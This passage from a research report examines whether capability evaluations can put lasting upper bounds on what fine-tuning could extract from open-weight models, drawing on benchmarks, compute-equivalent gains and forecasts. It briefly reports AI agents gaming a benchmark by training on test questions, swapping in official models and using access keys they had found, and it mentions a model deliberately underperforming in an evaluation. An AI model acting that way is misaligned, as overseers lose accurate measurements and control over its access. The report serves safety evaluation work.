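The best agent tripled the base models' score, but adding worked examples to the prompt achieved most of that gain. The three Claude models came out within about five months of each other, so the agents were improving quickly.

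An average over seven subjects is also the wrong measure of what an attacker could do, because attackers usually want one skill. With a single narrow target, agents sometimes did better than the companies that made the models. On a test of calling software functions, an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version, and another run brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84%. Function calling is an easy case because it depends heavily on producing the right format. On graduate-level science questions, the best result was 33%, compared with Google's 31% and the 25% expected from guessing.

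Results varied widely from run to run. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. Rank and colleagues report averages because they want to compare agents, but an upper-bound claim has to cover the best run, since someone with a few hundred dollars could start ten runs and keep the best model.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the official model instead of training their own, or generating synthetic data with access keys they had found. When Rank and colleagues detected training on the test questions or a swapped model, they gave the run the base model's score. Training on the test questions would not help a real attacker, but using a stronger model without authorisation to generate data might, since it amounts to distillation that someone else pays for.

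The choice of agent also affects who can use this method. The most capable agents run on their developers' computers and may refuse to train a model for hacking. Users can run open-weight agents outside the developer's control, but in March 2026 these agents were of little use. GLM 5 reached 13.9% and Kimi K2.5 reached 10.3%, both below what a good prompt achieved without any training. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% with a general-purpose one.

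Those figures are already out of date. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) lists several systems that have since raised scores on PostTrainBench by organising the agent's work better. For example, DataMaster records which datasets an agent has tried and how well they worked, and AutoTrainess guides the agent through planning, data preparation, training and testing as separate stages. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks that developers can use to train models to be good at post-training. If that succeeds with open-weight models, anyone who downloads one will have a model with this skill.

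*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations of public models on tasks related to AI research. METR rates each task by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that depend on judgment than at coding, where software can check the result. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

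An AI agent can check most of its own work when fine-tuning a model towards a fixed benchmark, so upper bounds that rely on an attacker's lack of training skill are likely to expire soon, and sooner in cybersecurity than in biology. In cybersecurity, the agent can see at once whether its last change helped by testing whether the model captures a flag. In biology, the automated checks are mostly sets of questions, and an agent that optimises for those may raise the score much more than the practical skill it is meant to measure.

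## How far and how fast the ceiling has risen

The most direct way to measure how quickly an upper bound goes out of date would be to fine-tune the same released weights with each year's best recipe, at the same cost, and record the scores. No one appears to have published such a series. Researchers have instead compared models that share weights, pre-training compute or only parameter count. Comparisons that hold less fixed tend to show faster progress.

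### Compute-equivalent gain

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, since five more points on a mathematics test may take more progress than five more on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

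1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model trained with five times the compute would have done equally well, the gain is 5. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would have an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ on that test. The same relationship means that a developer with better software needs less compute to reach the same capability, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

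Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often worked out a minimum from published scores. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20. Some of their other estimates were:

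| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rates 100 solutions and submits the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |
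| The same, with a vote among many answers | over 6 in science, over 2,000 in mathematics | about 10% | at least 16 to 64 times higher |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's early training on human feedback | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey gained more than 5, and some gained more than 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

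These figures are rough. The definition assumes that developers use training compute optimally, but GPT-3 dates from before researchers worked out how to divide compute between a model's size and its data. Beating it therefore took less than a true 20-fold advantage. Readers also can't simply multiply the gains from several techniques, because Davidson and colleagues could not say how much a combination would improve a model.

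The gain can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of compute, f(C), where the better method needs only C/f(C) to match what the older one achieves with C. A technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 5 for a small model might cut it by a factor of 2 or 20 for a large one.

The choice of baseline matters even more for an upper-bound claim. Davidson and colleagues mostly compared enhanced models with plain ones. A developer who has already fine-tuned a model and given it tools has captured some of the gain they measured, so only later improvements can push the model past the bound.

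Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024, was one such improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve of score against compute for earlier GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the actual compute. For Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates of the equivalent compute multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The training and letting the model think for longer each contributed a factor of about three to that central value.

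All of this assumes that each reasoning model started from its predecessor's weights, which Epoch AI considers plausible but uncertain. The gains varied by benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI expects reasoning training to keep helping most where answers are easy to check.

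### The same weights, trained further

In March 2024, METR published an early measurement of how far post-training could take a single base model. It ran GPT-4 as an agent on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model in a simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, June 2023 version, same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
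| The same model with METR's improvements | 38% ± 6 |

METR's improvements included better prompts, more tools and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at every step. The improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable after competent fine-tuning to act as an agent, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

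The rise from 5% to 30% is a good reason not to base an upper bound on a base model without post-training. But the rise probably overstates the effect of post-training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and had chosen some tasks because a GPT-4 agent could do them.

The 8 points are much weaker evidence about later years. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but no access to the weights. METR had not tried several obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. o1 came out six months later, and the DeepSeek-R1 distillations four months after that.

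*Thomson* (2026) describes a comparable and similarly modest gain, which another developer achieved by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already post-trained. The average score over four groups of tests rose from 65.1 to 71.9. With about four times as much computation per question, the original model scored 71.2 and the new one 73.9. An evaluator who had allowed the original model that extra computation would have anticipated most of the 6.8-point gain without any training. But the developer wanted a better general-purpose model. An attacker who cares about only one skill can sacrifice the others, and so might improve that skill by more.

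PostTrainBench, the test in which AI agents fine-tune four small base models, comes closest to a repeated measurement because the weights and the budget stay the same. Clark notes in *ImportAI 449* that the score more than doubled within months, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 21.5% for GPT-5.2. However, the agents were still far below the companies' own versions of the same models, so they were mostly approaching a level that people could already reach.

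*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares independent reinforcement learning runs on two base models. Runs that started from the same model improved largely the same problems. Between the two models, the correlation in improvement was only 0.25, even on problems that both could sometimes solve before training. This suggests that one serious run is a good guide to what other people will get from the same weights with similar methods, but a poor guide to which tasks a different base model will become able to solve.

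### A percentile fitted to thousands of models

The largest study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), holds pre-training compute fixed instead of weights. It covers about 7,000 evaluations of models released between 2022 and 2026. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone could submit an open-weight model, and the researchers ran about 2,000 themselves. Many entries were fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, so the collection shows what a large and varied group of developers achieved from similar starting points.

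For each of six tests, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile of scores, the level that only 2% of models exceed, as a function of the base model's pre-training compute C:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + bz), where z = log₁₀ C

σ is again the logistic function, so as compute increases, the estimate rises from near y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. The constants a and b determine where and how steeply it rises, and b cannot be negative.

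To fit a curve near the top of the scores rather than through the middle, the researchers used a penalty that weights models above the curve more heavily than models below it. A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 to the penalty, while a model 10 points below it adds only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Minimizing the total penalty therefore moves the curve up until about 2% of the models remain above it.

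Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering three months each. They fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next. If the next period brings 500 new models, about 10 of them, or 2%, should score above the old curve. Chance could easily explain 12, but 40 would mean that the curve covers only 92% of the new models instead of 98%. This shortfall, called under-coverage, means that the level people can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute has risen.

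The results differed by test:

| Test | Content | Estimated 98th percentile at 10²⁴ operations | Did the old curve hold in the next period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Yes |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less well, mainly at first |
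| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems | 54% | No, the level kept rising |

On the four stable tests, coverage stayed within 2 points of the target, which is good for a forecast but loose for a safety claim. If the target is 98%, a 2-point error can mean that 4% of models exceed the curve instead of the intended 2%. Coverage also doesn't measure how far those models exceed it. Each test looked only one period ahead.

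The stability may depend partly on how the leaderboard tests models. The four stable tests are all multiple-choice, and the leaderboard scores them by which option the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it reason in writing first. On the two tests where the level moved, the model has to write an answer. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B, which could reason at length, scored 62% on the Diamond subset of GPQA, about 20 points above the estimate in the table. Its base model was trained with a few times more compute and the questions were not identical, which probably explains only part of the gap. A flat curve on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that post-training can't improve a model's answers to science questions.

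Results from an older version of the leaderboard, which used different tests, are also less stable. Scores on several of those tests, including school mathematics, jumped between the first two periods and levelled off by the third. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these tests were too old or that their answers had leaked into the training data.

Evaluators can infer little from a model's poor score before fine-tuning about how well it could score afterwards. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the curve for fine-tuned ones, but on hard mathematics and instruction-following they scored far below it. Base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less, whereas the best fine-tuned scores rose much more consistently with compute.

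#### The rise from 3% to 94%

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a second curve, based on the number of parameters and the release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th percentile rose as follows between the earliest and latest dates in the data:

| Test | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

These figures hold model size fixed but mix old and new base models, so they don't show the progress of any one released model. Developers now train small models on far more text than before. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. By that formula, Llama 2 13B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, while the newer Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, took 7.2 × 10²³. Someone who downloaded the older model can't benefit from the newer one's extra pre-training.

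The researchers also examined models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, and separated those built on old base families from those built on new ones. On five of the six tests, the curves fitted to leaderboard models still lay above the best later scores. Hard mathematics was the exception, but even there the ceiling rose mainly for models with a lot of pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of a general rise among smaller models, and the clearest outliers seem to belong to the new families.

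For old base families, then, the data show nothing like a rise from 3% to 94% after March 2025. This does not mean that old weights stopped improving. The last leaderboard curve may already include the effect of the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which came out in January 2025. Few skilled people also spend much effort on old base models once better ones exist. A developer whose old model is still dangerous enough to matter cannot count on attackers losing interest in the same way.

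Headline rates of progress call for the same caution. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, compares the models that used the least training compute to reach each level of capability. It estimates that the compute required falls about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. Much of that progress may come from better pre-training, which does not improve existing weights, so 60-fold a year is not the rate at which a released model improves.

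### Older models catch up

Fine-tuning can give older base models some of the apparent gains of newer ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than earlier models with the same pre-training compute.

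The newer models' developers had often included practice questions, or text that resembled them, in pre-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from cheating because the model practises the type of question without seeing the actual test. To remove the advantage, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. They then estimated the remaining difference with the model

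A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy rises at rate α once log C passes c. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy at equal compute. After the fine-tuning, θ was close to zero on both tests. Some older models that had scored no better than random guessing gained more than 10 points, while the newer ones improved much less.

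The whole experiment took about 10,000 H100-hours, or roughly 180 per model. At the illustrative $2 per hour, that is about $360 per model, which a hobbyist could afford. Pythia, one of the older families, dates from October 2022, before either of the mathematics datasets existed, so the result is a case of later data raising the scores of fixed weights.

When the researchers presented the MMLU questions without listing the options, the newer models had no significant advantage over the older ones even before the fine-tuning. The older models' gain on MMLU therefore reflected skill at answering multiple-choice questions more than additional knowledge.

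The older models also did not catch up on every benchmark. The gap disappeared on GPQA and MuSR, but it shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Level 5, and remained statistically significant on both. One explanation is that the practice material was a poor match, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Better-matched data might also have closed more of the gap on MATH Level 5, but nobody tested that.

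If a newer base model does much better on a proxy task than an older one trained with the same compute, the older model may need only some fine-tuning on similar tasks to match it. An evaluator can therefore treat the newer model's score as a warning that the older model may be more capable than its own score suggests.

### Does hacking behave like mathematics, and biology like a knowledge test?

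None of these studies tracked a dangerous capability over time, so any estimate of how quickly upper bounds on one expire is an inference. The simplest inference is that bounds in cybersecurity should expire quickly, as in mathematics, while bounds in biology should last longer, as on MMLU-Pro.

Software can check the answers to hacking exercises, as it can for mathematics problems, and this seems to be the similarity that matters most. The gains Zhuo and colleagues obtained by distillation fit this view, but OpenAI's small gain from training gpt-oss fits it less well, though that model was already well trained.

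Cybersecurity also requires knowledge, which *CyberCertBench* (2026) tests with questions from professional certification exams. It finds substantial improvement among models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. This improvement came with new base models, though not with all of them. Llama 4 did no better than Llama 3, and Gemma 3 did worse on average than Gemma 2. If scores on these exams respond to fine-tuning as MMLU-Pro scores do, fine-tuning an old model will not raise them much. Fine-tuning is more likely to improve a model's skill at carrying out attacks with tools.

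In biology, the comparison with knowledge tests works best when the model has to answer from memory. Base models already score close to the curve on such questions, and post-training has not removed the advantage of larger models. The comparison works much less well when an attacker has a browser and can look up the missing facts. It also fits badly with protocol debugging, which is the main basis for the biological bound for gpt-oss. Protocol debugging requires reasoning about a text the model can see, and software can check the answers, at least in part, when the errors are synthetic.

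How long an upper bound lasts probably depends more on the kind of task than on the field. A bound on recalling biological facts could last for years, while a bound on protocol debugging could fail as soon as someone finds a good way to train models for it. It is harder to predict how long a bound on practical laboratory work will last, because each check takes an experiment and there is no leaderboard for it.

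### The best attacker and the 98th percentile

A percentile suits Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which is to forecast what a competent team can expect from a given budget. The highest score in a group, by contrast, tends to rise as more people try, even if methods stay the same, and it may be flawed. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, called "Benchmaxx", scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model on the same base scored 8%. Leaked answers or training aimed at the test could explain the gap, but the researchers did not investigate it.

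An upper-bound claim covers everyone in the stated group, including the most successful. If each attempt at fine-tuning had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the curve, the chance that at least one of n attempts did so would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 50% for 35 attempts and 87% for 100. A popular open-weight model attracts many more than 100 attempts.

Leaderboard contributors also differ from the attackers in a safety assessment. Most worked with small models. In the first period, 167 entries were based on Llama 3 8B and only 26 on Llama 3 70B, so the data are scarcest for the large models that worry developers most. The curve's biggest errors also occurred among models with medium to high compute. Many contributors wanted a good general assistant or a high place in the ranking, and few had the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

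Some of these differences instead tend to make the measured rates too high. Thousands of enthusiasts optimising for a public test may get closer to the limit on that test than a single attacker would on a private goal, and contamination inflates their scores. Ordinary benchmarks also have plenty of practice material, while an attacker may not find any for a dangerous task. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low for a particular threat, and a developer cannot tell which without retesting the same weights on the dangerous skill itself.

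## Allowing for techniques that do not exist yet

A developer about to publish a model's weights can test them only with existing methods. To make claims about later years, it has to add an allowance for progress. Researchers disagree about whether such an allowance can support an upper bound.

### Can a test set an upper bound at all?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish only lower bounds on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether a model that failed could have done better with other methods. Their main example is Project Naptime, which improved results on a test where GPT-4 Turbo had exploited only 5% of the flaws, though it did so largely with known methods. They add that a model can learn from material in its prompt. A model that fails at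 one part of a dangerous task might therefore learn the missing skill during use.

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse, since it depends only on what people can get out of a model. Evaluators would have to consistently get more out of it than any attacker could, perhaps by working with a version that has no safety training or by fine-tuning a model that attackers can't fine-tune. Current evaluations fall short of that standard, in their view, and publishing the weights removes the evaluators' advantage. An upper-bound claim covers a stated group of people, so the concession leaves room for such a claim about a hosted model but gives little support for one about a model with open weights.

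Shah and colleagues worry about the same sequence of events. If a developer deploys a model widely without much elicitation, a technique discovered later may reveal that the model had too few safeguards. But they see no clear point at which to stop elicitation, because there is always some further way to improve a score. One rule would be to put in more quality-adjusted effort than an attacker would. They think this is probably too conservative and leave the question open.

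The rule looks more reasonable for open weights, because the developer cannot add safeguards after release. But a team cannot use a method that nobody has invented, however much effort it puts in. In early 2023, even a team with ten times an attacker's budget could not have used direct preference optimization, which had not yet been published.

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), Clymer argues that a red team can stand in for particular attackers if it is at least as dangerous as they are. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for instance, probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and is probably more skilled. This comparison holds while the model and the available methods stay fixed. Over several years, however, attackers can also use whatever other researchers publish, and no developer can assemble a stand-in for "the entirety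 of the ML research community".

Clymer therefore recommends forecasting and monitoring improvements. The developer treats a long deployment as a series of short periods with fixed methods, and repeats the test as methods advance. The red team keeps up with the terrorists because it can read the same papers.

This works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, a condition that Clymer states. With open weights, a repeated test can reveal that the bound has failed, but the developer can't withdraw the copies. The comparison also suits lone attackers better than governments, since outsiders don't know how much skill a government could apply.

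On hosted models, the disagreement is mostly about whether evaluators can do the work well enough. For open weights, none of these authors has a way to rule out a future technique, so the developer has to rely on a forecast and leave room for it to be wrong.

### Safety margins at METR and in the cyber inability template

In METR's (2024) example protocol, evaluators run the model on a set of tasks and combine the results into one number. They raise that number to allow for further training or elicitation, then compare it with the threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision being made. If the decision is whether to publish the weights, the adjustment has to allow for other people's fine-tuning.

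The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the last. Adding up the model's success rates across the levels gives a total L, which converts into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. A continuous scale lets a developer state its margin as a number. If the threshold were 8 hours and the margin a factor of four, the measured horizon would have to stay below 2 hours. This margin does not cover measurement error. To be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold, evaluators repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold. Otherwise, they treat the model as above it.

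Companion guidelines from METR (2024) ask the evaluators to sign declarations that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that the margin will cover later progress. Ideally, a second team tries to beat the score, and someone eventually compares the model's actual performance with the forecast. The comparison is the most valuable step because it would show whether developers' margins tend to be too small.

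Goemans and colleagues handle future techniques within a complete argument about hacking. Their template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one:

1. The developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. It has to cover at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. One example is a technical person without security training, with up to $1,000 and several weeks, who looks for flaws in critical infrastructure.
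2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks and sets the score at which the model would lift that person to the level of a more skilled attacker.
3. Evaluators measure the model's score, with and without human help.
4. The developer argues that the evaluators did not miss any ability that this attacker could bring out.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are ways a claim could turn out to be false. Two of them undermine step 4. Some people keep their improvements to a model secret, and a government may have better training data than the evaluators. For both, Goemans and colleagues propose setting the capability threshold low enough that somewhat better real-world performance would still be harmless. They also suggest watching public leaderboards and developer forums for new methods.

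A low threshold provides a safety margin, but the template doesn't specify how large that margin should be. The margin also only delays the expiry of a bound, because the threshold is fixed while new techniques can keep raising the model's maximum capability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a model with open weights may require more foresight, since nobody can take it offline.

Under their definition, elicitation is inadequate if evaluators do less than the attacker's "reasonably foreseeable" capabilities would allow. This leaves room for argument too, because a developer could take it to cover only published techniques. A claim about open weights should still allow for stronger teacher models, because after the DeepSeek-R1 distillations anyone can foresee that they will appear, even if nobody knows when.

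Regulators have begun to ask developers for safety margins. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers quantify a margin to account for gaps in their evaluations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of likely attackers.

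The margin a developer needs depends on how much risk it will accept, and few developers state this clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and every company received less than 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate.

### The SaferAI forecast

To choose a margin, a developer needs to estimate how fast a released model improves as people apply later methods to it. Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted such an estimate for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. Their central figure is a tenfold compute-equivalent gain per year.

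They collected techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023 and sorted them into five categories. For each technique they estimated the gain on an "average task", often by lowering a published figure that seemed specific to one benchmark. They then combined the categories:

Total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

C₀ is the gain from the most useful category, C₁ from the next, and so on. M expresses how well the categories work together. If M is 1, their gains multiply in full, and if it is 0, only the best category counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, partly by intuition. Other defensible values give very different results:

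| M | Gain per year | Total gain by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 4 times | about 1,200 times |
| 0.6 | 10 times | about 45,000 times |
| 0.8 | about 40 times | about 2.4 million times |

The last column applies the formula to their final estimates for the five categories, which are 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among several answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

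Lifland and colleagues describe the work as incomplete, with a good deal of guesswork, and ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. The "average task" has no clear definition, and researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does best. People also used more computation on enhancements over the period, which accounts for part of the trend.

Enhancements to a fixed model should also have diminishing returns, which the forecast does not capture. For example, Lifland and colleagues say that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit GPT-2's gain there to less than 10,000 times. Their formula gives a gain of 45,000 times for the average task, so the total is probably too high for at least some models.

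Lifland and colleagues gave no weight to learning from a teacher model, because the teacher must be substantially bigger than the student. This makes the forecast too low for open-weight models, since anyone improving an old one can use a newer model as the teacher. Learning from a teacher produced the large gains in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 distillations. The forecast's data also end before reasoning training appeared.

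The forecast is best treated as a placeholder until someone runs the experiments that Lifland and colleagues recommend. Researchers would apply many combinations of techniques to the same base models and track the scores directly, preferably on tests relevant to dangerous capabilities.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer shows that its model would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. If methods multiply effective compute by g every year, the margin lasts

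t = ln 6 / ln g years.

| Improvement per year | A sixfold margin lasts | Margin needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 243 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 years | about 1,000 times |
| 10 times | 0.8 years | 100,000 times |
| 40 times | 0.5 years | about 100 million times |

The threefold rate is an illustration, and the others come from the SaferAI forecast. Diminishing returns would probably set in long before a fixed model improved 100,000-fold, so the last column mainly shows that nobody can extrapolate these rates over five years. It also shows how little protection a sixfold margin gives a developer whose weights will circulate indefinitely.

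A single technique can use up the margin much sooner. A fivefold gain, which most techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues exceeded, would reduce the margin to 1.2. That would last another two months at the threefold rate or one month at the tenfold rate. A twentyfold gain would take the model past the threshold by a factor of more than three.

The formula for t holds only if progress is smooth. Suppose progress still averages threefold a year but comes from techniques that each bring a ninefold gain and appear at random, about once every two years. The first such technique would use up the margin. The chance that one appears within t years is 1 − e^(−t/2), or 22% within six months and 55% within 1.6 years. A developer willing to accept a 5% chance of failure could rely on the margin for only about five weeks.

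The calculation also assumes that performance on the dangerous task improves at the same rate as performance on the tasks used for the estimate, but measured rates differ widely between subjects. Discussing its GPT-4 experiments, METR (2024) suggests that gains may be faster on dangerous tasks because these may be further from anything the model's developer has already optimised for, which would leave more easy improvements to find. Scarce training data could slow those gains.

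The sixfold margin also assumes that the evaluators found the best score the model could reach at the time, and that the developer can measure a sixfold margin on the test. If the evaluators underestimated the model by a factor of two in effective compute, the real margin is threefold, which lasts one year at the threefold rate and less than six months at the tenfold rate. If scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold increase raises them by 10 × log₁₀ 6, or 7.8 points. Meta's scores for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b on SecureBio's tests were uncertain by 6 to 9 points. On a test that noisy, a developer could hardly distinguish a sixfold margin from none.

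### Wording a claim that can stay true

A developer can make its claim more durable by stating the conditions under which it holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* makes scope one of the four components of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. A claim about fine-tuning might read:

> On 1 December 2026, nobody with $1 million of computing at current prices, public data and any method published by that date could bring this model above 40% on the listed tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The margin is sixfold in effective compute. If methods improve threefold a year, it will last until mid-2028.

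The first sentence describes a single day, so if it is true, it stays true. The other two contain the forecast, its end date, and an assumption that outsiders can check.

Narrow wording makes a claim less useful. If the claim covered only "the methods we tested" instead of any published method, the developer could hardly be wrong, but readers would learn little about real attackers. An end date also leaves later years uncovered. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical industries, a safety case stays in use from the start of development until decommissioning. Released weights have no decommissioning date, so a developer that publishes them takes on a risk that continues after its claim expires.

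Stating a probability would also help. Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest assigning a level of confidence to each one and using these to work out how confident to be in the conclusion. If a bound rests on five independent premises, a developer that is 95% sure of each should be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

### Testing harder than an attacker could

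The alternative to a larger allowance is a stricter test, which gives the evaluators advantages that attackers will not have for some time.

An evaluator can allow for future techniques by training the model on better data than any attacker has, such as worked solutions by leading experts. Where experts are still better than any model, their solutions can take the place of a future teacher model's. If the model stays below the threshold even after this training, the claim already covers teachers of that quality. The quality of the data matters, since weak demonstrations left much of the password-locked models' hidden skill undiscovered.

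But expert solutions are expensive, and in dangerous fields the evaluator has to protect them from theft. They may also be poor training examples. Clymer points out that AI agents often work best in ways people would not choose. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model that imitates people might therefore do worse than one that finds its own approach through reinforcement learning.

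**Training on the test tasks.** An evaluator could go further and train the model on the test itself. No outsider could find more relevant practice material, so if the model still failed, that would be strong evidence of inability. A pass would mean little, because the model might have memorised the answers. METR advises against training on solutions to the test for this reason, but it is trying to avoid overestimating a model, and overestimation is the safer mistake when setting an upper bound.

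Training on closely related tasks makes memorisation less likely but reintroduces other errors. Clymer imagines a developer that has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five of them. A model that deliberately underperforms on just one of the other five would go undetected, much as Oak did in the UK exercise. If a model never succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning with checked rewards has nothing to strengthen, so a failure after such training may be due more to the method than to the model's limits.

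Evaluators can sample a model hundreds of times to look for rare successes that later training might make reliable. A developer that wants to show what a model cannot do needs a large sample. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, but this is right only when the aim is to show what an agent can do.

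The same work recommends letting a person step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test, such as a refusal or a CAPTCHA. This makes the measurement stricter, and also more realistic, because an attacker would do the same.

METR asks evaluators to read the record of each failed attempt and decide why it failed. Some failures are "spurious", meaning that a little training or better software would fix them on almost any task. Examples include refusals, formatting errors and giving up with most of the budget unused. Evaluators should correct these or count the attempt as a success. An attempt that fails because the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea still counts as a failure.

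This allows directly for future techniques, because it credits the model with improvements that someone is likely to make soon. It would be informative for gpt-oss, whose failures on the hacking challenges came mostly from poor working habits. Not all of these failures would count as spurious. METR treats giving up on an approach too easily as a trade-off, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another, and it lets evaluators choose whether to correct such failures. Scoring the challenges with and without correcting these failures would show how much of the cybersecurity bound depends on such habits.

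## When to test again, and what a failed test can change

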